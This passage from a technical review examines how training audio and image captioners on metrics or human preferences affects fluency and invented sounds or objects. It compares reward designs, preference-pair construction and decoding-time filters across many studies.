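### Broken sentences from training on CIDEr

Audio researchers had relied on SPIDEr, the average of CIDEr and SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions. According to *Automated Audio Captioning* (2022), an overview of the field, SPICE was meant to ensure accuracy and CIDEr was meant to ensure fluency. But *CoNeTTE* (2023) points out that CIDEr runs from 0 to 10 and SPICE only from 0 to 1, so CIDEr has much more influence on the average. It also notes complaints that repetition hardly changes a caption's SPIDEr score.

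Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Automated Audio Captioning Fluency Through Data Augmentation and Ensemble Selection*, optimised captioners for CIDEr using self-critical training, the method from image captioning. They measured the result with SPIDEr and with SPIDEr-FL, which applies FENSE's rule by dividing the SPIDEr score of each flagged caption by ten. In one model, the training raised SPIDEr from 0.291 to 0.320 but lowered SPIDEr-FL from 0.290 to 0.154.

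These figures give a rough idea of how many captions were broken. If flagged captions would otherwise have scored as well as the rest, a flagged share $f$ multiplies the average score by $1 - 0.9f$. On that assumption, the flagged share was under 1% before the training and about 58% after it. It was about 35% after training with a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller.

One resulting caption was "a fishing line is being wound up and a keys in". Kim and colleagues then combined models trained with and without CIDEr, and the combination described the same recording as "a fishing reel is being wound up and a bell is ringing". They rightly call this more fluent, but they do not say whether the recording contains a bell. The new caption replaced a fragment about keys with a definite claim about a bell, which might be a correction or an invention.

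DCASE, an annual competition for systems that analyse sound, ranked captioners by SPIDEr-FL in 2023. The combined system from Kim and colleagues' team had the highest SPIDEr score, 0.344, but the fluency penalty reduced this to 0.315. It came second to a system that scored 0.327 on both measures. Another of the team's entries, trained on CIDEr, scored 0.335 on SPIDEr, which would have placed it second of 29 systems, but its SPIDEr-FL score of 0.231 placed it 26th.

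*Expanding on EnCLAP with Auxiliary Retrieval Model for Automated Audio Captioning* (2024) describes a high-ranking system that dealt with the problem at the last step. It generated several candidate captions, discarded those that the detector flagged, and ranked the rest by how well they matched the recording. This removes broken sentences without favoring smooth captions over plain ones.

These penalties were reasonable, because optimising for a score had made captions less fluent. That is the opposite of the problem the hypothesis describes. None of the results show whether the grammatical captions named more sounds that were not in the recording than the ungrammatical ones did.

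### A captioner trained on listeners' choices

Hegde and colleagues, at the chip company Qualcomm, came closest to testing the hypothesis directly. In September 2025 they took an audio captioner trained by imitation, trained it further on human preference, and had people compare the two versions. The captioner was tiny by current standards, with about 15 million parameters, because the company wanted it to run on small devices.

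For public recordings, they reused the FENSE raters' choices, keeping only the 3,028 pairs on which the raters were unanimous. They also collected 4,424 choices about the company's own recordings. In both cases, people weighed correctness and naturalness together in a single choice. Keeping only unanimous choices makes the data more reliable, but it probably removes many close comparisons, such as one between a fluent caption with one doubtful sound and a plainer, more accurate caption.

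The reward model uses CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining), which has one encoder that turns sound into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training brings the vectors of a recording and its caption closer together. Hegde and colleagues fed the recording's vector and the caption's vector, each 512 numbers long, into a small network that outputs a score from 0 to 1. They trained this network on the raters' choices, using the Bradley-Terry model.

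This reward model receives the evidence, unlike the one in Wen and colleagues' reading task. But it receives only CLAP's summary of the audio, which may leave out a noise as faint as the one behind the rain.

The added pairs, which include an unrelated caption, train the reward model to reject captions that describe the wrong scene. Whether it also penalises a caption that gets the scene right but invents a dog depends on which captions the raters preferred.

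#### Longer captions and the length penalty

The captioner then learned by self-critical training, with the reward model's score in place of CIDEr. In early experiments it mainly exploited the reward by writing longer captions. Hegde and colleagues countered this with a penalty:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} - \alpha\left(1 - \frac{L_e}{L_c}\right)\max(0,\, L_c - L_e)$$

Here $L_c$ is the caption's length, $L_e$ is the expected length, which they set to 13, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the penalty. They used an $\alpha$ of 0.4 for AudioCaps and 1.0 for the company's recordings.

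If length is measured in words, caption B has 15 and loses $0.4 \times (1 - 13/15) \times 2$, or about 0.11, at the weaker setting. A 20-word caption loses 0.98, almost the whole range of the reward. But "Rain falls steadily as a car drives past and a dog barks" has 12 words and loses nothing, so the penalty discourages "in the distance" but not the mention of a dog.

The length limit makes the experiment more informative about wording, because the trained captioner could not win just by writing much longer captions. But captions below the limit could still get longer, and the study doesn't report average lengths before and after training.

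### Results on four sets of recordings

Hegde and colleagues separated ordinary recordings from hard ones. They classed a company recording as hard if annotators had found both of the original captioner's attempts unsatisfactory. AudioCaps has no such labels, so they chose the 250 recordings on which the original captioner had the lowest FENSE scores as the hard ones.

The table gives the share of comparisons that the preference-trained captioner won, excluding ties, and the share that the reward model predicted. Audio-text similarity measures how close CLAP's vectors for the recording and the caption are. Similarity to references is the Sentence-BERT score without the grammar penalty. Arrows run from the original captioner's score to the trained captioner's score.

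| Recordings | Wins, human judges | Wins, reward model | Audio-text similarity | Similarity to references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps, ordinary | 47.97% | 51.80% | 0.3517 → 0.3231 | 0.5947 → 0.5836 |
| AudioCaps, hard | 53.93% | 59.14% | 0.2546 → 0.2572 | 0.4565 → 0.5007 |
| Company, ordinary | 53.41% | 64.51% | 0.3015 → 0.2820 | 0.5392 → 0.5371 |
| Company, hard | 59.11% | 69.88% | 0.2425 → 0.2282 | 0.5194 → 0.5607 |

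On the company's recordings, people preferred the trained captioner to the original, even though its captions matched the audio less well as measured by CLAP. On ordinary AudioCaps recordings, CLAP scores also fell after training, and people slightly preferred the original. On hard AudioCaps recordings, CLAP scores rose slightly, and people slightly preferred the trained captioner.

The human judgments covered at most about 250 recordings per set. If each recording counts once, chance could move a win rate at that sample size by six or seven points in either direction, so only the 59.11% win rate clearly differs from 50%.

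The gains on hard AudioCaps recordings need particular care because of how the researchers chose the recordings. Almost any change to a captioner will improve its average on the recordings where it did worst. Combining the two AudioCaps sets removes this effect. Over all 957 recordings, the trained captioner won about half of the comparisons, audio-text similarity fell from 0.326 to 0.306, and similarity to the references hardly changed (0.559 before and 0.562 after).

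In every set, the reward model predicted a higher win rate than people gave, by about 4 to 11 points. Some gap is expected because the captioner was optimised for that reward, but it suggests that the captioner learned to raise its reward in ways that did not make people prefer its captions. The captioner's win rate on ordinary AudioCaps recordings rose from 43.55% to 47.97% when the researchers trained the reward model on choices about both AudioCaps and Clotho, rather than AudioCaps alone.

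#### Whether grammar explains the preference

The share of broken captions can be estimated from the study's FENSE scores, as it was for Kim and colleagues' models. On AudioCaps as a whole, the estimated share fell from about 20% to 16% with training. On the company's recordings, it was between 12% and 14% before and after training, for both ordinary and hard recordings.

So better grammar does not seem to explain the raters' preference on the company's recordings. The estimates are rough, and the detector misses about a quarter of faulty captions, but a large improvement in grammar should still have been visible. The raters may have liked more natural wording, which the detector does not measure, or found the captions more accurate.

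### How well CLAP similarity detects invented sounds

This study's case for the fluency hypothesis depends largely on the fall in audio-text similarity. The idea of using CLAP to detect invented sounds comes from earlier work at the same company. In *Parameter Efficient Audio Captioning with Faithful Guidance Using Audio-Text Shared Latent Representation*, Sridhar, Guo and colleagues (2023) had a language model take captions of 50 Clotho recordings and add sounds that a sound recogniser had rated as unlikely. CLAP scores averaged 0.70 for faithful paraphrases and 0.36 for the altered captions.

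The difference is clear, but the test compared each caption with a human caption, not with the recording. Hegde and colleagues report the similarity between caption and recording, and Sridhar and colleagues did not test whether that measure detects invented sounds. The altered captions also contained up to three unlikely sounds, which should be much easier to detect than one plausible sound, such as a dog.

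CLAP similarity looks less encouraging in direct comparisons with listeners' ratings. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) used 2,405 pairs of sounds and texts that people had rated from 0 to 10 for how well they matched. The rank correlation between these ratings and similarity under LAION CLAP, the version behind Hegde and colleagues' reward model, was 0.280. It was 0.201 for natural recordings, excluding computer-generated ones. Most natural recordings probably came with fairly good captions, which leaves less variation to detect, but there is also less variation when one compares two working captioners.

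CLAP is better at detecting one clear mistake in a caption than at matching people's choices between captions. In the noun-replacement test, Lee and colleagues found that LAION CLAP scored the original caption higher than the altered one 85.3% of the time. It agreed with people's choices between two captions of a recording 69.2% of the time. A fall in similarity is therefore some evidence of lower accuracy, but the noun test covers only replaced sounds, not sounds added to an otherwise correct caption.

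*BRACE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced both tests, found that CLAP concentrates on the main sounds and often overlooks quiet background ones. A model might invent something like the dog in caption B because of a faint noise, and faint noises are what CLAP represents worst. *BRACE* also found that a fragment with the right sound words can score higher than a complete sentence. Training a captioner to write more naturally could therefore lower the similarity score even if it named the same sounds.

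CLAP can also be too lenient. Mahfuz, Guo and Visser (2024), in *Resource-Efficient Reference-Free Evaluation of Audio Captions*, note that it tends not to penalize captions for confusing similar sounds, such as a whirring machine and a helicopter. They consider this fair to a captioner that has only the audio, but acknowledge that users may not accept such mistakes.

Qwen3-Omni would now be a more convincing check on the trained captioner than CLAP similarity. When Lee and colleagues had it grade each caption against its recording, it scored the original above the altered caption 98.2% of the time, though it may have detected some of the replaced nouns from the text alone, as Li and colleagues' image reward models did with inserted falsehoods.

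### Two readings of the study

The hypothesis would explain why people preferred the new captions for the company's recordings even though those captions matched the recordings less well. The reward model starts from the same CLAP vectors as the similarity score, yet training raised the reward and lowered the similarity. The reward model must therefore have learned something from the raters' choices that CLAP similarity doesn't measure, possibly a preference for natural wording.

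On this reading, the results for ordinary AudioCaps recordings show the limits of the effect. Similarity fell there too, but raters did not favor the new captions, perhaps because they noticed the errors or because the wording had not improved enough to make up for them.

The captions may instead have become more accurate in ways that CLAP cannot measure. On the company's hard recordings, where the preference for the trained captioner was strongest, the captions' similarity in meaning to the human references rose from 0.5194 to 0.5607. Adding absent sounds for style should usually lower that similarity. But on the company's ordinary recordings it was almost unchanged, so this argument explains only part of the result.

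One of the published examples supports the second reading. For a recording of men talking among buzzing bees, the original captioner wrote "A man is talking while a person is snoring". After preference training, it wrote "A man is talking while there is a continuous buzzing of an insect". The new caption replaces an invented sound with a real one but is no more fluent. Snoring and buzzing sound somewhat alike, so the correction may raise the CLAP score only a little. For the same recording, a version trained on reference captions invented a woman laughing.

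The researchers selected this one example, so it cannot show what happened on average. In another of their examples, the caption changed from "A musical genre is playing" to "A musical instrument is playing". People had heard a piano and either a ticking clock or knocking plastic. The new caption makes more sense, but like the old one it omits the second sound.

A third possibility is that the captions left out real sounds, which can lower similarity to the recording just as adding false ones can. Lee and colleagues cite another team's suggestion that annotators often prefer a concise summary to a list of every event. If the company's raters shared that preference, training could have led captions to mention fewer real sounds without adding invented ones.

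We can't tell from the study which reading is right because nobody counted invented events. The overall pattern fits the hypothesis but supports it only weakly, since the score dropped by about 0.02 and follows listeners' judgments so loosely. Hegde and colleagues already had people listening to the recordings and comparing the captions. Asking these listeners to mark whether each sound in both captions was present in the recording would have answered the question much more directly.

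### Other captioners trained on preferences

Few other audio captioners allow a comparable test. In *Optimizing CLAP Reward with LLM Feedback*, Ahn, Byun and colleagues (2025) combined a CLAP reward with feedback from a language model. They warn that a CLAP reward alone may push a captioner towards wording that people find unnatural. According to Hegde and colleagues, people rated the method higher than training on CIDEr. But the captioner learns the language model's preferences, which may not match a listener's.

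## Preference data and checks that penalise invention

Hegde and colleagues asked listeners which of two captions was better, and both accuracy and natural wording counted towards the answer. Preference training can also focus more narrowly on accuracy, using either pairs in which one caption is marked as worse because it is false or a reward that checks each claim. Several teams have done this for pictures and for sound. Their models' descriptions usually contained fewer invented objects or sounds afterwards, but some models' descriptions also included fewer real ones.

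### Extra facts and corrected phrases

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, the 2023 work behind the model LLaVA-RLHF, kept the usual method of training a reward model on choices between whole answers. Its main change was to give the reward model extra facts about the picture, such as captions. If the reward model cannot detect whether a picture contains a bench, the text may provide the answer. This compensates for weak vision only when the text covers the object.

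RLHF-V, a method from the same year, changed what people judged. Annotators corrected the wrong phrases in an answer instead of ranking whole answers. Suppose an annotator changes caption B to "Rain falls steadily as a car drives past and a faint noise continues in the distance". The corrected caption $y_w$ becomes the winner and the original $y_l$ the loser. DPO compares their log-probabilities, which are sums over words. If the first $k$ words are identical, their terms cancel:

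$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \sum_{i>k} \log \pi(y_{w,i} \mid y_{w,<i}, x) - \sum_{i>k} \log \pi(y_{l,i} \mid y_{l,<i}, x)$$

The comparison therefore leaves out the smooth opening about the rain and the car and begins at "dog" and "faint". The two captions are also about equally fluent, so training on the pair does little to make the model favour smooth wording. No one has to average true and false claims into one verdict either.

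Reward models trained on data of this kind can still generalise poorly. In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on several preference datasets and tested them on new pairs from six datasets. The model trained on RLHF-V's corrections chose the preferred description in 94.7% of new pairs from the same source, but in only 30.7% of pairs from the POVID dataset, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It may have learned what a corrected sentence looks like rather than how to check a sentence against a picture, as Li and colleagues' reward models seem to have done.

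### Separate rewards for truth and richness

Ye and colleagues proposed a method that needs no human choices. A language model splits each generated caption into the smallest statements that make sense on their own. Several open image models then check every statement against the picture and answer yes or no. A caption with $N$ statements gets two scores:

$$c_p = \frac{\text{number of correct statements}}{N}, \qquad c_r = N$$

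The score $c_p$ measures truth and $c_r$ measures richness. For each score, the researchers paired higher-scoring captions with lower-scoring ones and trained a separate reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then used reinforcement learning to train the captioner to maximise the sum of the two rewards.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 47.8% to 5.1%. The model's score also rose from 24.50 to 34.52 on a second test, which compares captions of 400 pictures with detailed human descriptions. That test combines accuracy with completeness, so the higher score suggests that the model did not reduce its errors just by saying very little.

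### Credit for each part of a description

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a separate reward for each clause or short sentence. For 5,000 COCO pictures, a model labelled each of 160 types of object as present or absent, whereas ordinary labels leave it unclear whether an unlisted object is really absent. The researchers checked samples of the model's labels and refined the instructions until they found no errors.

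The reward for one part of a description is

$$r = \begin{cases} -r_h\,\lambda_h(n_{\text{hal}}) & \text{if it names an absent object} \\ -r_{\text{reg}} & \text{if it names no objects} \\ r_g\,\lambda_g(n_{\text{new}}) + r_{\text{rep}}\,\lambda_g(n_{\text{rep}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $n_{\text{hal}}$ counts absent objects, $n_{\text{new}}$ counts real objects mentioned for the first time, and $n_{\text{rep}}$ counts repeated ones. The functions $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_g$ increase with the counts, and the other symbols are fixed weights. Training raises or lowers the probability of the words in each part according to that part's reward. It also limits the size of each step and penalises drift from the starting model.

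If the method worked on sounds, it would reward both "Rain falls steadily" and "as a car drives past" and penalise only the clause about the dog. The small penalty for naming nothing discourages the vague remarks about atmosphere that Hu and colleagues found at the end of long captions.

| Labels used in the test | Absent objects among those named, before | After | Coverage, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
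| The new labels, 160 types | 11.8% | 9.4% | 50.5% | 69.6% |
| Original COCO labels | 15.1% | 13.4% | 64.3% | 73.7% |
| AMBER, a separate test | 4.9% | 4.8% | 64.0% | 73.2% |

Most of the gain is in coverage. A rough calculation from these percentages suggests that, on the new labels, a description names about 38% more real objects than before but roughly the same number of absent ones. That is an improvement for a reader who wants to know what is in the picture.

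### A reward for fluency that depends on accuracy

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, reduced invention using a reward that includes fluency, although the fluency hypothesis would predict trouble for any such reward. Their method explores many possible continuations of a description. After each sentence, the model in training checks whether the sentence mentions anything absent from the picture, and the probability it assigns to "no" becomes a reward.

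A finished description also gets a score $q$ from 0 to 10 for consistency, fluency and lack of repetition. This score counts only if the description passes a test:

$$r_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} q/10 & \text{if every recognised object is in the picture's labels} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A well-written description therefore gets no reward from this term if it mentions even one object that isn't there. The researchers paired high-scoring descriptions with low-scoring ones for DPO, then repeated the process with the updated model.

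After three rounds, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that mentioned an absent object had fallen from 49.0% to 27.6%, and coverage on AMBER had fallen from 49.6% to 45.7%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, that share fell from 44.8% to 5.4% and coverage from 50.9% to 47.6%. Coverage fell much less than invention in both versions. But the labels cover only COCO's object types, so a fluent description could still earn the reward after inventing something outside that list.

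The same study gives evidence that models can also learn to invent by imitation, before anyone expresses a preference. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B to imitate 10,000 descriptions from a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, raised the share of its AMBER descriptions that contained an invention from 31.2% to 62.7%. After training on LLaVA's own descriptions, the share was 30.6%. Chen and colleagues argue that the stronger model describes details the weaker one cannot see, so the weaker one learns to guess. Longer descriptions probably account for part of the increase, because the share of named objects that were absent rose much less, from 7.6% to 9.2%.

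### Pairs that teach a model to say less

If the more accurate caption in a preference pair is consistently the shorter one, training can reduce invention simply by teaching the model to write less. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, ran into this problem while building pairs from a model's own answers. They added a hint to the instruction for one answer in each pair. A correct hint produced a better answer as the winner, or a false hint produced a worse one as the loser.

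With Qwen2-VL-7B, the winning descriptions averaged 95 tokens and the losing ones 185. Writing less was an easy way for the model to resemble the winners, and training on these description pairs alone made its captions more than 70% shorter.

Captions this short are less likely to contain an error, even if the individual claims are no more reliable. In one published example, the shortened caption had no errors but left out much of what the original correctly described.

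Khayatan and colleagues found two ways to keep preferred and rejected answers close in length. In the first, they gave contrasting hints for both answers, which then averaged 106 and 103 tokens. In the second, they took a model's description, replaced one sentence with a claim about an absent object, and had the model continue from there. The preferred and rejected answers then averaged 173 and 172 tokens, and the rejected answer kept most of the original's fluency and structure.

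The final training set mixed all three kinds of description pair with questions about objects. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 53% to 12%, and the model correctly rejected 76.5% of plausible absent objects, up from 58.5%. But it recognised 87.4% of real objects, down from 94.9%.

Another drawback of the training appeared in a test whose questions presuppose that an object is present. When the object was there, the original model always accepted the premise, but the trained model did so only 75.5% of the time. In the other cases, it denied that the object was there or declined to answer. The original model's perfect score means little, though, because it also accepted almost every false premise.

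### Teaching audio models about absent sounds

Ordinary audio captions seldom mention which sounds are absent. Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*, addressed this with LISTEN, a method in which a language model writes training examples that help an audio model distinguish present sounds from absent ones. A small adapter learns to connect the audio to the language model, whose parameters stay fixed. Kuan and Lee call the method "contrastive-like" because it contrasts present and absent sounds and does not use people's choices between captions.

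They report fewer invented sounds and no serious loss on existing audio questions. *From Alignment to Advancement* (2025) describes a similar approach with both positive and negative examples. Its models did about as well as other public models on general audio questions but fell behind two Qwen models on questions about acoustic scenes. These results come from tests of question answering rather than captioning.

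#### False answers that are just as fluent

In *AHA*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs in which the quality of the wording should not reveal the correct answer. They took recordings with several sounds from the AudioTime dataset and generated questions about which sounds occurred, in what order and how often. The winning answer came from the recording's caption. They instructed a language model to write the losing answers by inventing a sound, reversing the order of events or changing a count. Ten volunteers helped select losing answers that read plausibly but contradicted the recording.

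The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni on these pairs with ordinary DPO. They evaluated it on their own test, which is also called AHA-Eval but is unrelated to Seth and colleagues' test. The error rates changed as follows.

| Type of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out an audible event | 70.6% | 53.8% |
| Inventing or misnaming a sound | 70.6% | 64.1% |
| Wrong order or relation between events | 30.5% | 15.9% |
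| Wrong count or duration | 69.6% | 52.6% |

The model left out fewer events, so it did not improve by saying less. But inventing or misnaming a sound, the error that matters most here, fell least and remained very common. The training and test questions also came from the same set of templates. The two answers were similarly fluent but may have differed in other ways. One came from a caption and the other from a language model told to make mistakes, so the model may have learned from differences in how they were written.

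#### The same caption with a different soundtrack

Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026), in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, removed differences in wording altogether for some of their pairs. They worked with models that receive both video and sound, which often describe a sound because its source is visible. In these pairs the caption $y$ stays the same and only the soundtrack changes. Training should give

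$$\log p(y \mid v, a, x) > \log p(y \mid v, a', x)$$

where $v$ is the video, $a$ its own soundtrack, $a'$ a soundtrack from another clip and $x$ the instruction. The two sides have identical grammar, tone and length, so only the sound can explain the preference. (DPO's original derivation does not strictly cover this case. The term that depends on the input cancels only when both captions have the same input. The formula can still serve as a training rule.)

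A second kind of pair combines the swapped soundtrack with an instruction to describe what can be heard. The preferred caption describes the new soundtrack, and the rejected one describes the picture. If a video of frogs carries the sound of a woman speaking and a cat meowing, a caption about the frogs is rejected even if it is well written.

Baid and colleagues drew preference pairs from 5,000 clips and added pairs from earlier work. In their main model, Video-LLaMA2, they adjusted only the connector between the audio encoder and the language model. On AVHBench's questions about whether a visible object was making a sound, precision rose from 68.6% to 78.2% and recall fell from 88.5% to 82.8%. Half of those questions concern real sounds, so the rate at which the model wrongly answered yes about silent objects must have fallen from about 40% to 23%, while the share of real sounds it missed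 rose from 11.5% to 17.2%.

They also tested captions. The CIDEr score of the model's audio captions rose from 13.1 to 30.6 on clips whose soundtrack did not match the video, and from 27.9 to 43.6 on the original clips. This suggests that the captions described the sound better, although CIDEr does not count invented sounds. The trained model still failed to detect a brief clink of coins behind speech.

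*ATTEST* (2026) turns a similar comparison into a reward for describing long recordings. The model describes a recording, then describes it again after the method has corrupted short stretches so that the original events in them are no longer audible. If both descriptions name an event in one of those stretches, the method penalises that event, because it probably came from the model's language prior.

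#### Repeated rounds for video with sound

In *video-SALMONN 2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from a model's own captions. The model wrote two captions for each training video, and GPT-3.5 compared each one with a list of the events in a reference caption, counting the missing and invented events. The caption with the lower total was treated as the preferred one, and the researchers dropped pairs with nearly equal totals.

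In the rain example, caption B has two errors for a recording with three events, because it misses the noise and invents the dog. "Rain is falling" also has two errors, because it misses the car and the noise. Under this rule, adding an event lowers the expected number of errors if the event is more than 50% likely to be in the reference. This standard is clearer than a listener's overall impression, but it still rewards naming a dog that is 60% likely to be there.

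The training objective adds a term for imitation to the DPO loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference caption and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The researchers ran six rounds, and after each one the updated model became the new point of comparison. On their test of 483 videos, the finished model missed 10.0% of events and invented 12.9%, both relative to the number of events in the reference. The model they started from missed 23.3% and invented 27.4%. However, that model could not hear, so the improvement combines the effects of adding sound, ordinary training on captions and DPO.

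Tang and colleagues found that training with plain DPO stalled after several rounds, and that the imitation term made it more stable. Training only on captions also slightly weakened the model's answers to questions about videos, so they added such questions to the last round. An earlier version of the work, *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning* (2024), used a further stage called "rebirth tuning" to restore performance on tasks other than captioning. Tang and colleagues do not report damage to the model's prose, which might be expected from repeated optimisation, but the main tests count events and correct answers, so they would not reveal a modest change in style.

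### Checks that leave the model unchanged

Developers can also try to stop inventions while a finished model is writing. *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding* (2025) introduced a method that compares the model's predictions with and without the recording. In its general form, this kind of decoding gives each possible next word $w$ the score

$$(1+\alpha)\log p(w \mid \text{audio}) - \alpha \log p(w \mid \text{no audio})$$

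where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. A word gains if the recording makes it more likely.

Suppose the rain caption has reached "and a", and take $\alpha = 1$. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.30 with or without the recording, while "faint" has 0.15 with it and 0.03 without. Ordinary decoding would choose "dog". The corrected scores are equivalent to $0.30^2/0.30 = 0.30$ for "dog" and $0.15^2/0.03 = 0.75$ for "faint", so the method chooses "faint". But if a real, quiet bark raised the probability of "dog" only to 0.35, its score would be 0.41, still below the score for "faint". The method may therefore suppress a real sound when the model detects it poorly and would have predicted it anyway.

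Soi and colleagues tested audio-aware decoding on eight models. For all eight, it reduced unsupported answers to questions that presupposed an absent sound. It also helped at least six models with each of the other kinds of misleading question. Some results got worse, especially for Qwen2.5-Omni. These questions do not measure how many real sounds a caption would lose.

A related method for pictures, which contrasts the model's predictions for a picture with its predictions for a noisy copy, gives reason for caution. When Khayatan and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, recognition of real objects fell from 94.9% to 86.5%, and the share of captions with an absent object stayed at 53%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, that share rose from 37.8% to 49%. The method drew words at random, whereas the other models in the comparison always took the most probable word, which may explain some of the harm.

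#### Asking the model again

A model can sometimes deny an object it invented when asked about it directly. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 pictures, then asked it about each absent object it had mentioned, for example "Is there a clock in the image?" Removing the objects it denied cut the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 49.0% to 36.0%.

The researchers asked only about objects they already knew to be absent, so the check could not remove a real one. In ordinary use, the check would have to cover every object in the description and would probably remove some real ones too.

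#### Deleting unsupported sounds

*REVE* (Song, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) measured that drawback for sound. Its method finds the names of sounds in a finished caption and matches them to AudioSet's classes. A small trained component then scores how likely each sound is to be present, using vectors the audio encoder has already produced. If a sound's score is too low, the program deletes the phrase that names it.

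With Qwen2-Audio, the method removed 92.9% of the mentions that AudioSet's labels did not support and kept 75.6% of those the labels did support. Out of 1,000 original mentions, 844 were unsupported and 156 were supported. About 60 unsupported and 118 supported mentions remained afterwards, so about a third of the remaining mentions still had no support in the labels.

The starting rate of 84% is far higher than in other tests of free descriptions, probably partly because the labels are incomplete. If the labels omit a sound that is in the recording, deleting it counts as a success, so the true loss of real sounds could be larger than measured. The researchers chose the threshold to keep about 75% of supported mentions, but a developer who cares more about coverage could choose a more lenient one. With the same 75% target, the method removed 80.1% of unsupported mentions for Qwen2.5-Omni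 and 74.3% for SALMONN-13B.

Song and colleagues also compared sources of evidence. A filter based on the probabilities of the caption's words removed only 33.3% of unsupported mentions, while keeping 81.0% of supported ones, so a model's confidence in the word "dog" is a poor guide to whether there was a dog. Using the language model's last internal layer raised the reduction to 75.5% and lost about as many supported mentions as the full method. The encoder's vectors were the most useful. Much of the information needed to reject an invented sound is therefore present before the language model starts to write, which fits what Sun and colleagues found when they traced individual inventions.

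### What controlled comparisons isolate

Each method changes several things at once, so before-and-after figures show only that the method works as a whole. A few studies also changed one part and kept the rest the same, which gives a better idea of what a reward needs to include.

One such part is what the reward measures. Ye and colleagues trained the same models with the truth reward alone, with the richness reward alone, and with both. The table gives the test score that combines accuracy and completeness.

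| Reward | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.50 | 25.55 |
| Truth | 25.21 | 26.23 |
| Richness | 10.03 | 15.11 |
| Truth and richness | 34.52 | 37.73 |

Rewarding only richness, meaning more statements, did great damage, which the researchers attribute to the lack of any check on accuracy. A reward for true statements alone hardly helped. The richness reward became useful once false statements were penalised. The combined score does not show how much of the damage came from invented objects, but the reward for wording did not change.

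#### The size of the unit

Long and colleagues kept the labels the same and varied how much text each reward applied to. When a whole description received one penalty based on its invention rate, that rate fell to 4%, but coverage also fell sharply. A single false object lowered the reward for every true statement around it, so saying less was safest. Other methods that scored whole responses also led to descriptions with fewer facts. In one setting, the average fell from 41.6 facts to 31.7 with one method and 24.3 with another.

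Giving the whole description a combined score for accuracy and coverage had the opposite result. Coverage rose, but the invention rate also rose, to 17%. This is surprising, because Nguyen and colleagues reduced invention with a score of the same form, $2PR/(P+R)$. The models' starting points may explain the difference. A small gain in coverage $R$ raises this score $(P/R)^2$ times as much as an equal gain in accuracy $P$. By the new labels, Qwen2.5-VL began with $P = 0.882$ and $R = 0.505$, so a point of coverage raised its score about three times as much as a point of accuracy. InstructBLIP, one of Nguyen and colleagues' models, already had a coverage of 71%, so it had less to gain from naming more objects.

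Smaller units are not always better. When Long and colleagues assigned rewards to individual objects, training became unstable, and the descriptions covered more but also invented more. They attribute this to the loss of coherence between words that belong together. A clause could still separate the dog from the rain while remaining a meaningful claim.

#### Access to evidence

The same researchers also tried the method with different labels, and found that the model learned to mention the things that the reward could confirm. Training with the original COCO labels raised coverage of those labels from 64.3% to 78.8%, but raised coverage of the wider set of 160 types only from 50.5% to 52.0%. Training with the wider labels raised coverage of the wider set to 69.6%.

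Baid and colleagues found a similar result for sound. They trained a model to prefer a description of the sound over a description of the picture, with and without swapping the soundtrack. The pairs without swaps gave the lowest accuracy. When picture and sound agree, a model can guess the right audio caption from the picture, so the preference does not force it to use the recording. Chandna and colleagues' retest, in which access to the full story improved accuracy, is consistent with this.

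None of these comparisons varies fluency while holding accuracy constant. Chen and colleagues' reward comes closest to allowing such a test because it already includes a score for fluent and consistent writing. Their main ablations remove that score and its accuracy condition together. Training two models with the score, one with the accuracy condition and one without, then measuring absent objects and coverage in both, would show whether rewarding fluency makes a captioner invent more when errors are not penalised.
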